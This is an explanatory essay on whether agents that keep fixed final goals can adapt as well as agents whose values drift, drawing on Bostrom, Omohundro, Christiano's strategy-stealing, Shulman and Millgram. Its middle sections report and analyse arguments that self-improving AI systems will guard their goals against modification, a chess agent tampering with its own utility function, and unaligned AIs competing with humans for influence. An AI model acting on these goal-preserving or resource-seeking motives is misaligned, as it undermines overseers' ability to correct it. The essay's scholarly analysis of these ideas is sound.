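# Can agents with fixed final goals adapt as well as agents whose values drift?

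## What the question is and what its terms mean

Value drift is a change in what an agent or its successors ultimately want that the agent's earlier goals did not call for. The term comes up mostly in discussions of the far future, where people wonder whether their descendants, human or artificial, will care about anything they care about now. The narrower question here is whether agents that keep the same ultimate goals forever, and change only their methods, can adapt to a changing world as well as agents that let the goals themselves change.

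Katja Grace, an AI researcher, gave an example about food in a 2023 conversation with the economist Robin Hanson. The game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases it in *Tales from the Drift Wars* and warns readers not to treat his version as a quotation. Grace enjoys broccoli, and she likes eating food that she enjoys. She would accept a change in which foods she enjoys, but she does not want to lose the underlying thing, which is having food she likes to eat.

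Suppose a blight wipes out broccoli. Someone like Grace can learn to enjoy lentils without changing what she ultimately cares about. Now suppose her remote descendants run on electric current, and keeping a mouth, a stomach and time for meals uses up a lot of their resources. Switching to lentils doesn't help them. They can keep having meals and accept the loss, postpone meals until they have enough resources to spare, or stop caring about food. The dispute is over whether they would ever compete better by ceasing to care about food than by postponing meals.

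### Goals, rules of thumb and limited agents

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it serves another goal. The test is whether the agent would still want the thing if it no longer served any other goal. Grace's taste for broccoli resembles an instrumental goal in the way that matters here, because she would trade it for any other taste that served the same purpose. It is not a standard example, since broccoli is more an instance of enjoyable food than a means to it.

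Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent is more likely to achieve its current final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent them from changing. It has no such reason to preserve its instrumental goals, which an intelligent agent will routinely revise as it learns more. An agent has instrumental flexibility if it changes every strategy, habit and instrumental goal as circumstances require but never changes its final goals. A fixed-goal agent is an agent, or a line of successors, whose final goals do not change.

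An agent's line of successors matters as much as the agent itself. Software agents might copy themselves, swap memories and rebuild their own minds, and Bostrom suggests that for some purposes it would then make more sense to count agents by their final values than by their bodies or personalities. Counted this way, a lineage that keeps its goals survives even if it replaces all its machinery, but in an important sense it does not survive losing those goals, even if its machinery stays the same.

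People are bad at telling which of their goals are final and which are means to something else. When Grace worried about AI systems that only want to make profit, Hanson answered that people already want profit. Grace thought people want profit as a means to being liked. Hanson doubted that anybody knows. In Lantz's account, Hanson says people cannot tell whether they want profit in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make a profit, and Grace agrees.

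The distinction still holds despite this, because an agent can have a final goal without being able to name it, but observers are limited in what they can learn from behavior. Hanson adds that a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) inferred from a person's choices is precise only for options close to the ones the person actually took. So two agents with different final goals might act alike for centuries, until the world changed in a way that made their goals require different actions. An observer who then saw them diverge could easily mistake this for value drift, even though neither agent's values had changed.

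Real agents are also bounded, meaning they have limited time, memory, information and foresight. They cannot work out from their goals what to do on every occasion, so they rely on heuristics, which are rules for acting that take little computation and work in some environments. They follow these rules without recalculating them each time. Beren Millidge (2025), in *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, counts moral rules such as the prohibitions on stealing and killing as heuristics. Stealing usually goes badly for the thief because other people retaliate. An agent with enough computing power could identify the exceptions and would need the rule less, but people lack that power and so rely on the rule.

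A reader commenting under the transcript of Millidge's talk argues that heuristics do not bind the agents that use them very firmly. As a child, the commenter had a rule of asking their parents for lifts, and dropped it almost at once when it stopped being useful. They replaced an appointment calendar they had used for five years with a better one after a little thought, and say they would abandon a way of walking practised for decades on their first day in high heels. These examples are convincing for habits whose purpose and failure are both easy to see. A prohibition on stealing is harder to classify, because someone brought up on it may keep to it when theft would pay, and may be unable to say whether honesty is a rule of thumb that has outlived its use or something they want for its own sake. The commenter distinguishes real friendship from a useful habit of cooperation, arguing that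 people who merely find cooperation useful will turn on their allies once it stops being so.

### Three kinds of value change

Final goals can change by accident, by selection or by thought, and the argument about adaptability comes out differently for each.

Random drift is a change of goal that occurs regardless of whether the new goal benefits anyone. Copying errors and a lack of pressure both produce it. Millidge argues that an agent with slack, meaning room to depart from the best strategy without penalty, tends to drift, and that this tends to reduce its fitness because most changes away from an optimum are harmful. The argument is sound for an agent that starts at or near the optimum. It is weaker after the environment has shifted, because the agent's old position is no longer the best one and some random changes will improve its fitness. But random drift doesn't favour helpful changes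 over harmful ones, so it can produce adaptation only if something else selects the helpful ones.

Selected value change is value drift that spreads because the new values help their holders survive, grow or be copied. Hanson thinks human cultures got their values mostly this way. Suppose copying errors have left half the members of a lineage with a new goal, and the holders of that goal grow in number by 2 per cent a generation while the rest grow by 1 per cent. The new goal's holders make up about 73 per cent of the lineage after 100 generations and more than 99 per cent after 500. The goal spreads without anyone changing their mind or judging it to be better, and it need not be one that any of the founders could have been persuaded to adopt.

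The remaining kind is revision that an agent reaches by reflection or learning. Some of these revisions are straightforward because they serve the agent's existing goals. Bostrom lists several examples. An agent that others do not trust might make honouring its commitments a final goal, and let them verify the change, to get deals it would otherwise miss. An agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that is moved by compassion. Or it might delete a part of its goals that takes a lot of storage and will almost never make a difference. These changes are not value drift by the definition above, since they serve the earlier goals, but the agent no longer has fixed goals either. Anyone who uses such an agent as an example for either side should say that it falls between the two.

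The philosopher Agnes Callard discusses a harder case in *Aspiration*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, the podcast she makes with Hanson. By aspiration she means coming to value something new for its own sake, through a process that takes time and is partly under one's own control. She distinguishes this from self-cultivation, in which someone might train himself to enjoy exercise because he wants to be healthy. He has acquired a new taste that serves an old value, much as Grace might swap broccoli for lentils. But someone who works at classical music with only a glimmer of what is good in it, and eventually comes to love it, has on Callard's view gained a value that the old ones did not already contain.

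Hanson's reply is that this person has learned something about his values and has not changed them. He offers a diner who thinks he dislikes mushrooms, enjoys a lasagna with a few in it, then a mushroom sauce, then a plate of nothing else, and has to admit that he likes them. Standard decision theory describes this without any change of values. The agent assigns a value *u*(*x*, *s*) to each option *x* in each possible state of the world *s*, and ranks options by the average

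Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*x*, *s*),

where *p*(*s*) is the probability of the state. Learning alters *p* and leaves *u* alone. Let the plate of mushrooms be worth 10 to the diner if he is a person who likes them and −5 if he is not. While he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that he is such a person, the plate is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, and he declines. Once the sauce has raised the chance to 80 per cent the plate is worth 7, and he eats. His behaviour has reversed and *u* is what it always was.

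Callard objects that one could equally say a student who has learned some geometry has found out she was always the sort of person who would believe it, which would be an odd way to describe learning. Her point has some force, because Hanson's redescription fits nearly any change if the states include enough possible selves. The choice of description matters because, if the music lover has only discovered what he already valued, a fixed-goal agent can do the same, and learning gives no advantage to agents whose values change. If he has acquired a new final goal, he has done something that a fixed-goal agent by definition cannot do.

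In history these kinds of change are mixed and hard to separate. Lantz also paraphrases a conversation between Hanson and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks most people of the ancient world would, on reflection, endorse most modern values, such as the rejection of slavery. Hanson thinks argument is a fairly weak cause of changes in values, and that people's attitudes mostly follow the world they live in. A commenter on Grace's post *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* likewise expects arguments about values to have little influence on how values change. Mowshowitz's and Hanson's claims are compatible, because a change could spread by helping the societies that adopted it and still be one their ancestors would have accepted if someone had argued for it.

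### What it takes to match a drifting rival

The claim that a fixed-goal agent can match a rival whose values drift can mean any of three things, and people who disagree about it often have different meanings in mind.

The weakest claim is that, whatever the rival does, some plan would let the fixed-goal agent do the same. For example, one lineage might have gardens as its final goal, while a rival lineage has come to want wealth for its own sake. The first lineage can save and invest exactly as the rival does and plant its gardens later, which is known as strategy-stealing. A stronger claim is that the fixed-goal agent also adopts each new behaviour as soon as the rival does. The strongest claim adds that it then uses no more resources than the rival to maintain that behaviour.

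Reach requires only that a suitable plan exists, so an agent can have reach and still fail to find the plan or carry it out. The gardeners must notice that conditions have changed and work out that saving now means more gardens later. They may have to work this out again each time somebody proposes planting a few roses this spring. A rival that simply likes saving doesn't need this reasoning. The three claims are equivalent for an agent with unlimited computing power, which can do the reasoning effortlessly, but not for agents with limited computing power.

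The failures also differ in how much damage they do. Suppose that resources grow by 5 per cent a year once an agent adopts the right strategy, and not at all before then. If the gardeners adopt it five years after their rival, they remain 22 per cent poorer than the rival from then on. If the world changes ten times and they are five years late each time, they end with about 9 per cent of the rival's wealth. A running cost compounds even without further changes. If it lowers the gardeners' growth rate by a tenth of a percentage point, they are 9 per cent behind after a century and 61 per cent behind after a thousand years.

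Value drift also has disadvantages. A useful new goal has to arise before selection can spread it, and most new goals will not be useful, so the agents that hold them fail. In the example of the two growth rates, the better goal took 100 generations to spread from half to about three quarters of the lineage. An agent that can reason its way to the new behaviour in an afternoon, as the commenter did with the calendar, adapts far faster. Drift is therefore not obviously the faster way to adapt, since that depends on whether reasoning or selection is quicker in the case at hand.

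All three yardsticks measure influence, meaning how much wealth and power a lineage ends up with. They do not measure how well anyone's original goals have fared, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose the gardeners start with 100 units of wealth, all meant for gardens. If they keep their goal, they grow to 300. If their goals drift, they grow to 10,000, of which 1 per cent still goes on gardens. The drifting lineage is more than thirty times as rich but spends a third as much on gardens. Grace made the same objection to Hanson, that her descendants might gain vast resources but be so altered that she would find nothing of value to her in them. Hanson disputes the alteration more than the logic, since he expects even artificial descendants to inherit many human concerns. Bostrom's reason for guarding one's final goals is also no weaker if drifting lineages turn out to dominate.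 It may be true both that such lineages spread and that no agent, judging by its own goals, has any reason to found one.

The comparison uses the working assumption that an agent can copy its goals to its successors exactly, with no loss of resources or opportunities. Without this assumption, a drifting lineage might win only because it didn't use resources to check its offspring, which would not be evidence about adaptability. The assumption covers only copying, so agents still need resources to store their goals and reason from them. Real agents may also lose resources or opportunities by copying their goals faithfully. Millidge imagines an agent that declines to send a probe to a distant galaxy because it expects the probe's values to diverge from its own.

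## The case that a fixed goal costs nothing in adaptability

People who think a fixed goal is no handicap usually argue that an agent that wants something other than power can still gather power as fast as any competitor, as long as it postpones pursuing what it wants until the competition is over. In 2012 Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, worked out this argument for an extreme case, a competition for the whole reachable universe.

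### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Shulman argues that a civilization that values welfare can compete with one that values only expansion, by expanding first and producing welfare later. Suppose two civilizations start near each other, at about the same time, in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians like to turn star systems into large numbers of people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts only want to expand as quickly as possible, and produce little welfare or even misery on the way. If the Eudaimonians used their stars to support happy people from the start, they would have fewer resources for building ships. But they can expand at very nearly the maximum speed until they reach the most distant galaxies they will ever reach, and only then turn their resources to producing welfare.

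The Eudaimonians' probes still have to carry some record of the expansion's goal. Shulman assumes that the fastest way to spread is with von Neumann probes, machines that fly to a star, build copies of themselves from local material and send the copies on. Each probe needs an AI, star charts and a technical library, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to create happy lives might add one part in a billion to this. Data storage is itself a small part of the probe's mass, next to the engines and manufacturing equipment, so he thinks the instructions might slow travel by only a trillionth. In the time the Locusts travel 10,000,000,000 light-years, the Eudaimonians would travel 9,999,999,999.99, a gap that light crosses in under four days. The probes might not even need to carry the goal, because a short instruction to obey orders sent out later, behind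 the frontier, would be enough.

Whether so small a lag matters depends on how far the civilizations travel. Suppose, as Shulman does, that they begin ten light-years apart. Each is up to ten light-years closer to the galaxies on its own side, so with a lag of a hundredth of a light-year, the Eudaimonians would lose only the galaxies almost exactly midway. At a distance of ten billion light-years, they would get 49.95 per cent of the galaxies instead of 50. But the lag grows with distance. At ten trillion light-years it would equal the ten light-years between the starting points, and beyond that the Locusts would arrive first everywhere. Shulman accepts that any speed penalty would be ruinous in a universe with infinite resources. In ours, cosmic expansion puts galaxies more than a few billion light-years away out of reach. Over the distances that remain, he expects meteorite impacts, supernovas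 and the uneven spacing of stars to matter far more than the instructions.

He also considers what Robin Hanson calls burning the cosmic commons, using up vast resources for slight gains in speed. Locusts stranded behind the frontier might take whole solar systems apart to build rockets with one chance in ten trillion of catching up. The Eudaimonians would do the same wherever it gained them more resources than it used, since a larger territory will eventually hold more happy lives. They would burn less as unclaimed space ran out, and would have no reason to burn the last systems they settled.

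One reader of Shulman's post agreed but thought the plan took a lot of foresight and self-control. Someone replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another reader raised a more worrying objection, that if territory is hard to defend, the Eudaimonians may have to keep devoting everything to defence and never get to create happy lives. The answer was that the distances between stars are large, and that a civilization under threat could at least use its resources quickly. It might have to give up slow plans, such as extracting a star's energy over trillions of years to run more computation at lower temperatures. So the Eudaimonians might match the Locusts in the race and still get less happiness from their resources than they had planned.

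### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a similar argument about competition between humans and AI systems in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagines that unaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with what people want, control 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 per cent. Humans can expect to keep their share in the long run if, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the distant future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence.

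Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it. Christiano's argument requires flexible influence because people, unlike an AI with a fixed goal of making paperclips, don't yet know what they want in the long run. Money is the easiest example, since an AI working for humans can make the same investments as its rival and put the returns in the humans' bank account.

The term "strategy stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts, so the second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as though playing second. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible. The proof doesn't involve actually stealing a strategy, or show what the strategy would be. Similarly, Christiano expects an AI to find good moves by using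 whatever procedure its rival used, rather than by watching the rival and copying its moves. Wei Dai, who disputes much of the post in the comments, suggests "strategy matching" as a better name.

The calculation about shares comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, which deals with games where players divide a fixed total under rules that treat them all alike. Suppose ten of 100 players form a hostile coalition. The other ninety need only know how the coalition chooses its moves. They can then split into nine groups of ten, each using the same method and randomizing independently if the method involves chance. All ten groups are then in the same position, so each expects a tenth of the total, and the ninety together expect nine tenths.

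Minorities get no such guarantee. In one of Taylor's games, every player names an action and the total goes to those who named the most popular one. A majority can secretly pick an action at random, so outsiders can only guess, and with a million actions to choose from they almost always get nothing. A small fixed-goal lineage facing a united majority may lose this way however well it reasons. A small lineage whose values drift may lose too, so fixed goals are a disadvantage here only if drifting would get the lineage admitted to the majority.

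Taylor also doubts that copying is so simple outside games. The best way to gain resources depends on an agent's circumstances, such as its location, so an agent has to copy how its rival turns circumstances into a plan. It isn't obvious how to infer this from the rival's behavior. Suppose a rival on a riverbank gets rich by building watermills. An agent in a desert should copy something like "find the nearest source of energy and use it", but it might look at the mills and conclude only that mills are profitable.

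### Reasons to keep a goal and improve the rest

While Shulman and Christiano consider what agents could do without changing their goals, another line of argument considers what agents would choose if they could rewrite themselves. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Steve Omohundro argues that almost all self-improving AI systems will protect their goals from modification. He explained why in a talk the following March, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A system that makes its algorithms more efficient performs better for the rest of its existence, so almost any goal gives it a reason to do this. But a modification that subtly changed its goals would make it behave badly, by its current goals, for just as long. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them.

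Omohundro therefore expects such systems to study themselves carefully before changing anything. If their designers left a goal implicit in an algorithm, he expects the systems to write it out explicitly, so that later versions can replace the algorithm and still pursue the goal. He allows three exceptions. Two are close to Bostrom's cases of goals about one's own goals and goals that take too many resources to store. In the third, which Omohundro credits to Shulman, a system gains by acquiring a desire for revenge, even revenge that would leave it worse off, and letting its enemies see that desire. This exception is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that fixed goals don't limit adaptability, because the agent gets better treatment by wanting something new.

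Bostrom argues that a wide range of final goals give an agent reason to seek greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have reason to harvest distant stars for material to build defences and computers to plan with. If he is right, flexible influence is worth having even for very modest goals.

Bostrom also defends the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The case for fixed goals depends on something like this, because if only agents with certain final goals could cope with a new environment, an agent with a different goal would have to change it to adapt. But Bostrom admits that a very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and that an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

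Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form. In their model, each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. An agent whose present utility function is *u*₁ should rank its options by the expected value of

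*u*₁(*h*₁) + γ*u*₁(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₁(*h*₃) + …,

where *h*ₜ is the history up to step *t* and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about later steps. Every term uses *u*₁, including terms for times when the agent may have replaced it with something else.

Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug allowing it to swap its utility function for one that always returns 1. Suppose that ordinary play earns an average of 0.5 a step and that γ is 0.9, so that continuing to play is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If the agent judges the swap by the utility function it will have afterward, the swap is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and it makes the swap. But suppose the agent would stop playing chess after the swap and so earn no further reward under its current utility function, *u*₁. If it judges the swap by *u*₁, the swap is worth 0, and it keeps playing. Everitt and colleagues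 prove that if an agent evaluates the future with its current utility function and anticipates the effects of modifying itself, all its optimal policies leave its goal essentially unchanged. Hibbard had earlier proved only that at least one such policy exists.

The model also makes the idea of instrumental flexibility precise. A policy is a rule that determines the agent's next action from its history. A new utility function affects the world only through the policy it leads the agent to follow, so an agent that can adopt that policy directly can produce the same behaviour while keeping its old utility function.

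These results apply to perfect optimisers. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three assumptions behind them: the agent judges future scenarios by its current utility function, it can predict how modifications will affect its later policy, and its goal doesn't itself endorse being modified. Some common types of reinforcement learning system, which learn by trial and error from rewards, violate one of the first two. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) finds that when limited computation makes an agent an imperfect optimiser, self-modification can make its alignment with the original goal decay exponentially. Limited knowledge doesn't have this effect in the paper's model.

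Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, raise a different objection. They agree that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but deny that abandoning one is a failure of instrumental rationality. An agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. If they are right, we should be less confident that rational agents will keep their goals, but it doesn't follow that agents that do keep them will adapt less well. Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments give us reason to think that agents with fixed goals and ever-improving methods might exist. They don't settle how well such agents would adapt, since an agent can have excellent reasons to preserve a goal that ends up ruining it.

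### The argument in steps

Put together, the case runs as follows.

1. After the environment changes, a rival whose values have drifted follows some policy that succeeds there.
2. A fixed-goal agent can follow the same policy as a means to its own goal.
3. It therefore gains the same resources.
4. Later it spends those resources on its own goal.

Most of the dispute is about step 2. Bostrom argues something similar in a footnote about an agent that might become altruistic because its choice would be evidence of how similar agents elsewhere will choose. He says the agent could get an equivalent result by keeping its old goals and acting at each moment as if it had the new ones.

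Christiano considers the strategy-stealing assumption a good enough approximation to act on while studying how it might fail, though he doesn't think it is strictly true. He lists eleven ways it could fail. Another alignment researcher accepted most of the list but concluded that the assumption is more or less totally false. The list is about humans competing with AI, though, and some of it matters less when agents with fixed goals compete with agents whose goals drift.

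Christiano's most serious worry is that people may be unable to build capable AIs that share their goals. If every capable AI ends up wanting paperclips, building one is a good strategy only for someone who wants paperclips. He has a similar but smaller worry about institutions, which may be easier to build around short-term measures of success than around what people care about. He also lists value drift between human generations, which he considers the most obvious way that strategy-stealing has failed historically. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no clear way to act on them. This drift doesn't trouble Christiano much, partly because his own values are the product of many such handovers and he is inclined to allow his successors the same freedom. These are largely failures to pass a goal on, so they mostly don't arise under the assumption that goals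 can be copied without difficulty.

### Conditions the argument depends on

The argument requires a goal that the agent can still serve with resources it spends later. The Eudaimonians can wait because they value happy lives in the far future as much as happy lives now. By contrast, suppose an agent discounts the future by 7 per cent a year and its wealth can grow by 5 per cent a year. It values a unit of wealth saved for ten years at 1.05¹⁰/1.07¹⁰, or about 0.83 of a unit spent today, so it spends today and falls behind a patient rival.

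A goal that requires regular giving causes the same trouble. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Variants that leave a share for humans grow more slowly than those that don't, unless the expected penalty for keeping everything is at least as large as that share. If two equally wealthy variants double what they keep each round, but one first gives away a tenth of its wealth, that one has 35 per cent of the other's wealth after ten rounds and about half of one per cent after fifty. If it gave away only a trillionth each round, it would take nearly 700 billion rounds to fall to half the other's wealth.

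Christiano considers a case where humans spend only a tenth of their resources on influencing the future, while an AI with 1 per cent of the world's resources spends everything on it. The AI might then end up with about 10 per cent of the influence. He calls this a one-time advantage, and suggests that the majority could recover some of it by taxing savers. The advantage does seem to be one-time if people set aside a fixed portion for the future and leave it to grow. If they withdraw part of the returns every year, their loss compounds, as it does for the variant that gives away a tenth.

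A policy copied from a rival must also leave behind the resources the goal needs. Wei Dai points out that an unaligned AI might use up resources useful for human goals to get ones useful for its own. A lineage that wants gardens could get rich by copying a rival's strip-mining but have no soil left to plant in.

The case also fails if an agent's goal forbids the policy it would need to adopt. An agent with a final objection to deceiving anyone can't match a rival that prospers by deceit, however patient the agent is. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith bases his objections on conflicts like this. Christiano grants that strategy-stealing probably fails if people have strong scruples about how they acquire resources, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. He expects most short-term preferences to be compatible with defending oneself and accumulating resources, but he isn't confident.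 He adds that a large majority often needn't match a harmful strategy, because it can prevent the minority from using it.

The agent has to find the policy as quickly as its rival does and run it as efficiently. Wei Dai gives the example of playing chess against a superhuman AI. He could see that it was getting better positions, but he wouldn't know what to play, and he could only respond by handing every move to an AI of his own that aimed directly at winning. Christiano had said earlier in the same exchange that alignment is supposed to give the humans' AI a procedure that works as well as the rival's. Such a procedure would solve the problem in the chess example, but only if a search can be equally good whatever goal it serves, which is less clear for agents with limited computation.

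Coordination can also be a continuing disadvantage for people seeking flexible influence. They have to decide how to govern their joint resources before they know what they want to do with them, whereas AIs with simple, explicit goals may find it easy to agree on a compromise and pursue it together. Christiano doesn't think this will be a big problem, since people could share out the proceeds and bargain later, or hold a lottery for control.

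The argument requires that others not treat the agent differently because of its goal. Christiano imagines a world where 99 per cent of agents hold value X and 1 per cent hold value Y. The Y-agents might threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and the X-agents would have no way to copy the threat. He has no strong view of how serious this problem is, but could imagine it being a big deal. Taylor's theorem doesn't apply here, because it covers only games with a fixed total, and the Y-agents are threatening to destroy the total. Christiano is less worried about agents who take reckless risks, since he thinks extinction is much easier to cause deliberately than by accident.

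Some goals also attract more followers than others. It might be easier to persuade people to maximise the complexity of the universe than to pursue something subtler, and holders of the subtler values couldn't recruit as effectively. If an AI's goal is to do whatever a particular person wants, an enemy can also attack the AI by killing or manipulating that person. Christiano considers this vulnerability less important than the difference in how easily goals attract followers, partly because that difference matters even before powerful AI exists.

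Finally, the goal has to keep a clear meaning in the new environment. None of Christiano's eleven failures covers this, but flexible influence is useful only to an agent that can eventually say what to use it for. Bostrom briefly notes that an agent whose basic picture of the world changes may have to translate its goal into new terms. After ten billion years, the Eudaimonians might reach the last galaxy with about as many resources as the Locusts. But if their minds had changed so much that they could no longer say what counted as a person, or as a happy one, they wouldn't know what to build.

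## The case that new circumstances require new ends

The Eudaimonians might take billions of years to reach a point where their goal no longer guides them. In the interview *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, the philosopher Elijah Millgram argues that people can reach such a point by changing jobs. Someone who takes up a new kind of work may find that nothing she wanted before settles what is worth caring about in it. If so, better means to her old goals won't be enough, and she will need new goals.

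He argues against instrumentalism, the view that reasoning about what to do consists only in finding means to ends one already has. He agrees with the American pragmatist John Dewey that "I want it!" is a childish reason. A small child may very much want to throw her food, but her parents don't conclude that there is a good reason to throw it. Adults have badly grounded desires too, and often discover this only when they get what they wanted and are disappointed.

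### Migrating birds, Piltdown Man and career changers

Millgram thinks instrumentalism is a good theory for an animal about as simple as a migrating bird. Winter comes at the same time every year, so natural selection could make the bird want to fly south as winter approaches and north before spring. The bird has to find its way, but it never has to work out whether flying south is worth wanting.

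Piltdown Man, an imaginary species that Millgram names after a fossil hoax, is one step more flexible. Each individual adopts a ready-made programme early in life to suit its surroundings and follows that programme until death. One might become a beekeeper and another a cloth merchant. The species can live in many places, but a beekeeper whose bees die out can't become a merchant. Lumsden and Ulatowski, in *Casting Light Upon the Great Endarkenment*, a discussion of Millgram's 2015 book *The Great Endarkenment*, add that a Piltdown Man cannot even consider how things could have been different.

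In ecology, a weedy species moves from one niche to another, while a specialized species is finely adapted to one. *Practical reasoning for serial hyperspecializers* (Millgram, 2009) describes humans as both, because they adapt to each niche by changing their goals, priorities and guidelines instead of their bodies. Millgram calls such creatures serial hyperspecializers. Millgram's real-life example, which Lumsden and Ulatowski repeat, is someone who started out as a dancer, worked for an architecture firm that specialized in theatre design, moved to an IT department and became vice-president of a bank.

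Millgram argues that natural selection can't have supplied the goals a dancer or a banker needs, because it has no foresight. People have to work these goals out, and he thinks they can do so only through experience of the new activity. Each specialism has its own vocabulary and standards of good work, and specialists come to form their preferences in those terms. Outsiders, including people just starting in the field, therefore can't understand what a specialist wants.

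This shows that evolution couldn't have supplied goals as specific as a balanced loan book, but not yet that the banker's new goals are final. Evolution could have given people desires for food, safety and the respect of others, and a dancer with those desires can learn a bank's standards as a means to satisfying them.

Heather Douglas (2018), in *Resisting the great endarkenment*, also thinks Millgram exaggerates how closed specialisms are. Outsiders can become fluent enough to talk with experts in their own language, although only full experts can produce new knowledge in the field. Where success is hard to see, as in climate science, she thinks experts should have to explain their judgments to everyone else. If experts can do this, newcomers can begin to connect the field's standards with things they already care about. Perhaps nobody becomes a full expert without caring about those standards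 for their own sake, but that claim would need separate evidence.

The most dramatic case in Millgram's book has the same gap. As Lumsden and Ulatowski describe it, a Jewish philosopher in 1930s Germany has long followed his supervisor's advice, avoided basing life choices on outlandish rumours, and kept politics out of career decisions. As Nazi persecution grows, he has to abandon all these policies to survive and function. Millgram concludes that no single agent persists through the change. But the man presumably wanted to survive before 1933 too, so an instrumentalist can say that his policies used to serve his safety and his career, and that he dropped them when they stopped doing so.

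It is also unclear how many people are serial hyperspecializers. Douglas suspects that most never change careers substantially, though she admits that the data are poor, since most record changes of job, not specialism. Programmers who are promoted tend to manage other programmers, and coal miners often resist retraining. Lumsden and Ulatowski think people lie along a spectrum, with many closer to Piltdown Man than we would like to think. They add that a distinguished specialist can be stuck too, citing Bobby Fischer, who apparently couldn't use the intelligence that made him a supreme chess player to succeed at anything else.

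These doubts weaken the claim about the species more than the claim about adaptation. Millgram would expect people who can't acquire new goals to do badly when their work disappears. But a laid-off miner may do badly because they lack training, savings or a nearby employer, rather than new goals. Supporting Millgram's claim would require comparing workers who had the same opportunities but differed in whether they came to care about the new work.

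### Learning what matters from experience

Practical induction is Millgram's name for the way people find new ends. In ordinary induction, someone who has seen many metal spoons grow hot in soup concludes that metal conducts heat. In practical induction, someone generalizes from particular pleasant and unpleasant experiences to a conclusion about what is worth pursuing (Millgram 1997, *Practical induction*). A person tries something, is pleased or disappointed, and judges that this particular thing was good or bad. After several such judgments, she looks for what the good cases have in common and begins to pursue that.

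One of his examples is a woman called Michelle, who brings a tree back to life and finds that she enjoys it. She then learns that she enjoys it because it is a challenge. The second lesson is more useful for adaptation because it applies to situations that have nothing to do with trees.

The process needn't involve serious mistakes. Millgram suggests first trying the parts of a large ambition that are most likely to disappoint. Someone who dreams of owning a restaurant could spend a month buying vegetables at five in the morning before she mortgages her house. He thinks interest and boredom also narrow the search. A newcomer can't try everything and doesn't yet have standards for judging which parts of the work matter, but she can start with the parts that interest her.

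He gives his own career as an example. He went into philosophy expecting to solve problems permanently, so that he and others could build on the solutions. He came to think that philosophy has no such results, and that people who publish solutions give others material to take apart. But he tried both attempting solutions and taking apart other people's, and found both enormously rewarding. The example describes learning from experience well, but it is less clear whether he acquired a new final end, because he says the reward was a better understanding of the problems. A critic could say that he had wanted understanding all along and had been wrong about how philosophy provides it.

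Practical induction is also meant to solve an old problem about justification, which Millgram (1993) sets out in *Pleasure in practical reasoning*. If only a further desire can justify a desire, the chain of justification must go in a circle, go on forever or stop at a desire that nothing justifies. Philosophers who accept that the chain stops tend to regard the last desire as arbitrary. Millgram argues that experience can justify it, much as seeing rain can justify a belief about the weather.

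Some support for giving pleasure this role comes from outside his own work. In *Pleasure and Desire*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that pleasure and displeasure represent adaptive value and disvalue, roughly how good or bad something is for an organism's biological success. He thinks the information they carry about this explains their part in decisions and in learning what to value, and that they have a role in nearly all decision making. If he is right, people do have a general-purpose way of evaluating things they have never met before.

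### Whether pleasure is itself a fixed goal

An instrumentalist can accept nearly all of this and still deny that anyone's final goals have changed. On this view, Michelle wants pleasure. She learns that reviving trees gives her pleasure, then that challenges do, and she seeks them out as means. This takes only ordinary induction about causes, followed by means-end reasoning. The same holds for everyone who changes careers. A signal that ranks results as better or worse in every niche seems to work exactly as a fixed final goal would.

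Another of Millgram's examples makes the reply more persuasive. Lumsden and Ulatowski report that he imagines someone who divides her time between medical journalism, avant-garde installation art and a country home in a small town. She can't use the standards of journalism to decide how much an exhibition is worth, or those of the art world to decide how much time to give the neighbours. If she instead divides her time by noticing which activity is going well for her, it may seem that she ultimately wants things to go well for her.

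Millgram answers in *Practical induction* that pleasure is evidence about what is worth pursuing, not a goal, and people don't usually want evidence for its own sake. A cook tastes the soup to find out whether it needs salt, so a drug that made any soup taste perfect wouldn't satisfy her.

Someone who wants only pleasure can behave differently from someone who treats pleasure as evidence of what is worthwhile. Suppose a new employee rates her feelings at work from 0 to 10, and organizing deliveries averages 7 while filling in forms averages 3. She will choose to organize deliveries whether she wants pleasure or treats it as evidence. Now somebody offers her a harmless pill that makes everything feel like a 9. If she wants only pleasure, she will take it and no longer mind which job she does. If she treats pleasure as evidence, she may refuse, because on the pill she couldn't tell good work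 from bad. Even if she takes it for fun, she won't conclude that filling in forms has become worthwhile. Many people would probably react in the second way, and insofar as they do, pleasure isn't their only final goal.

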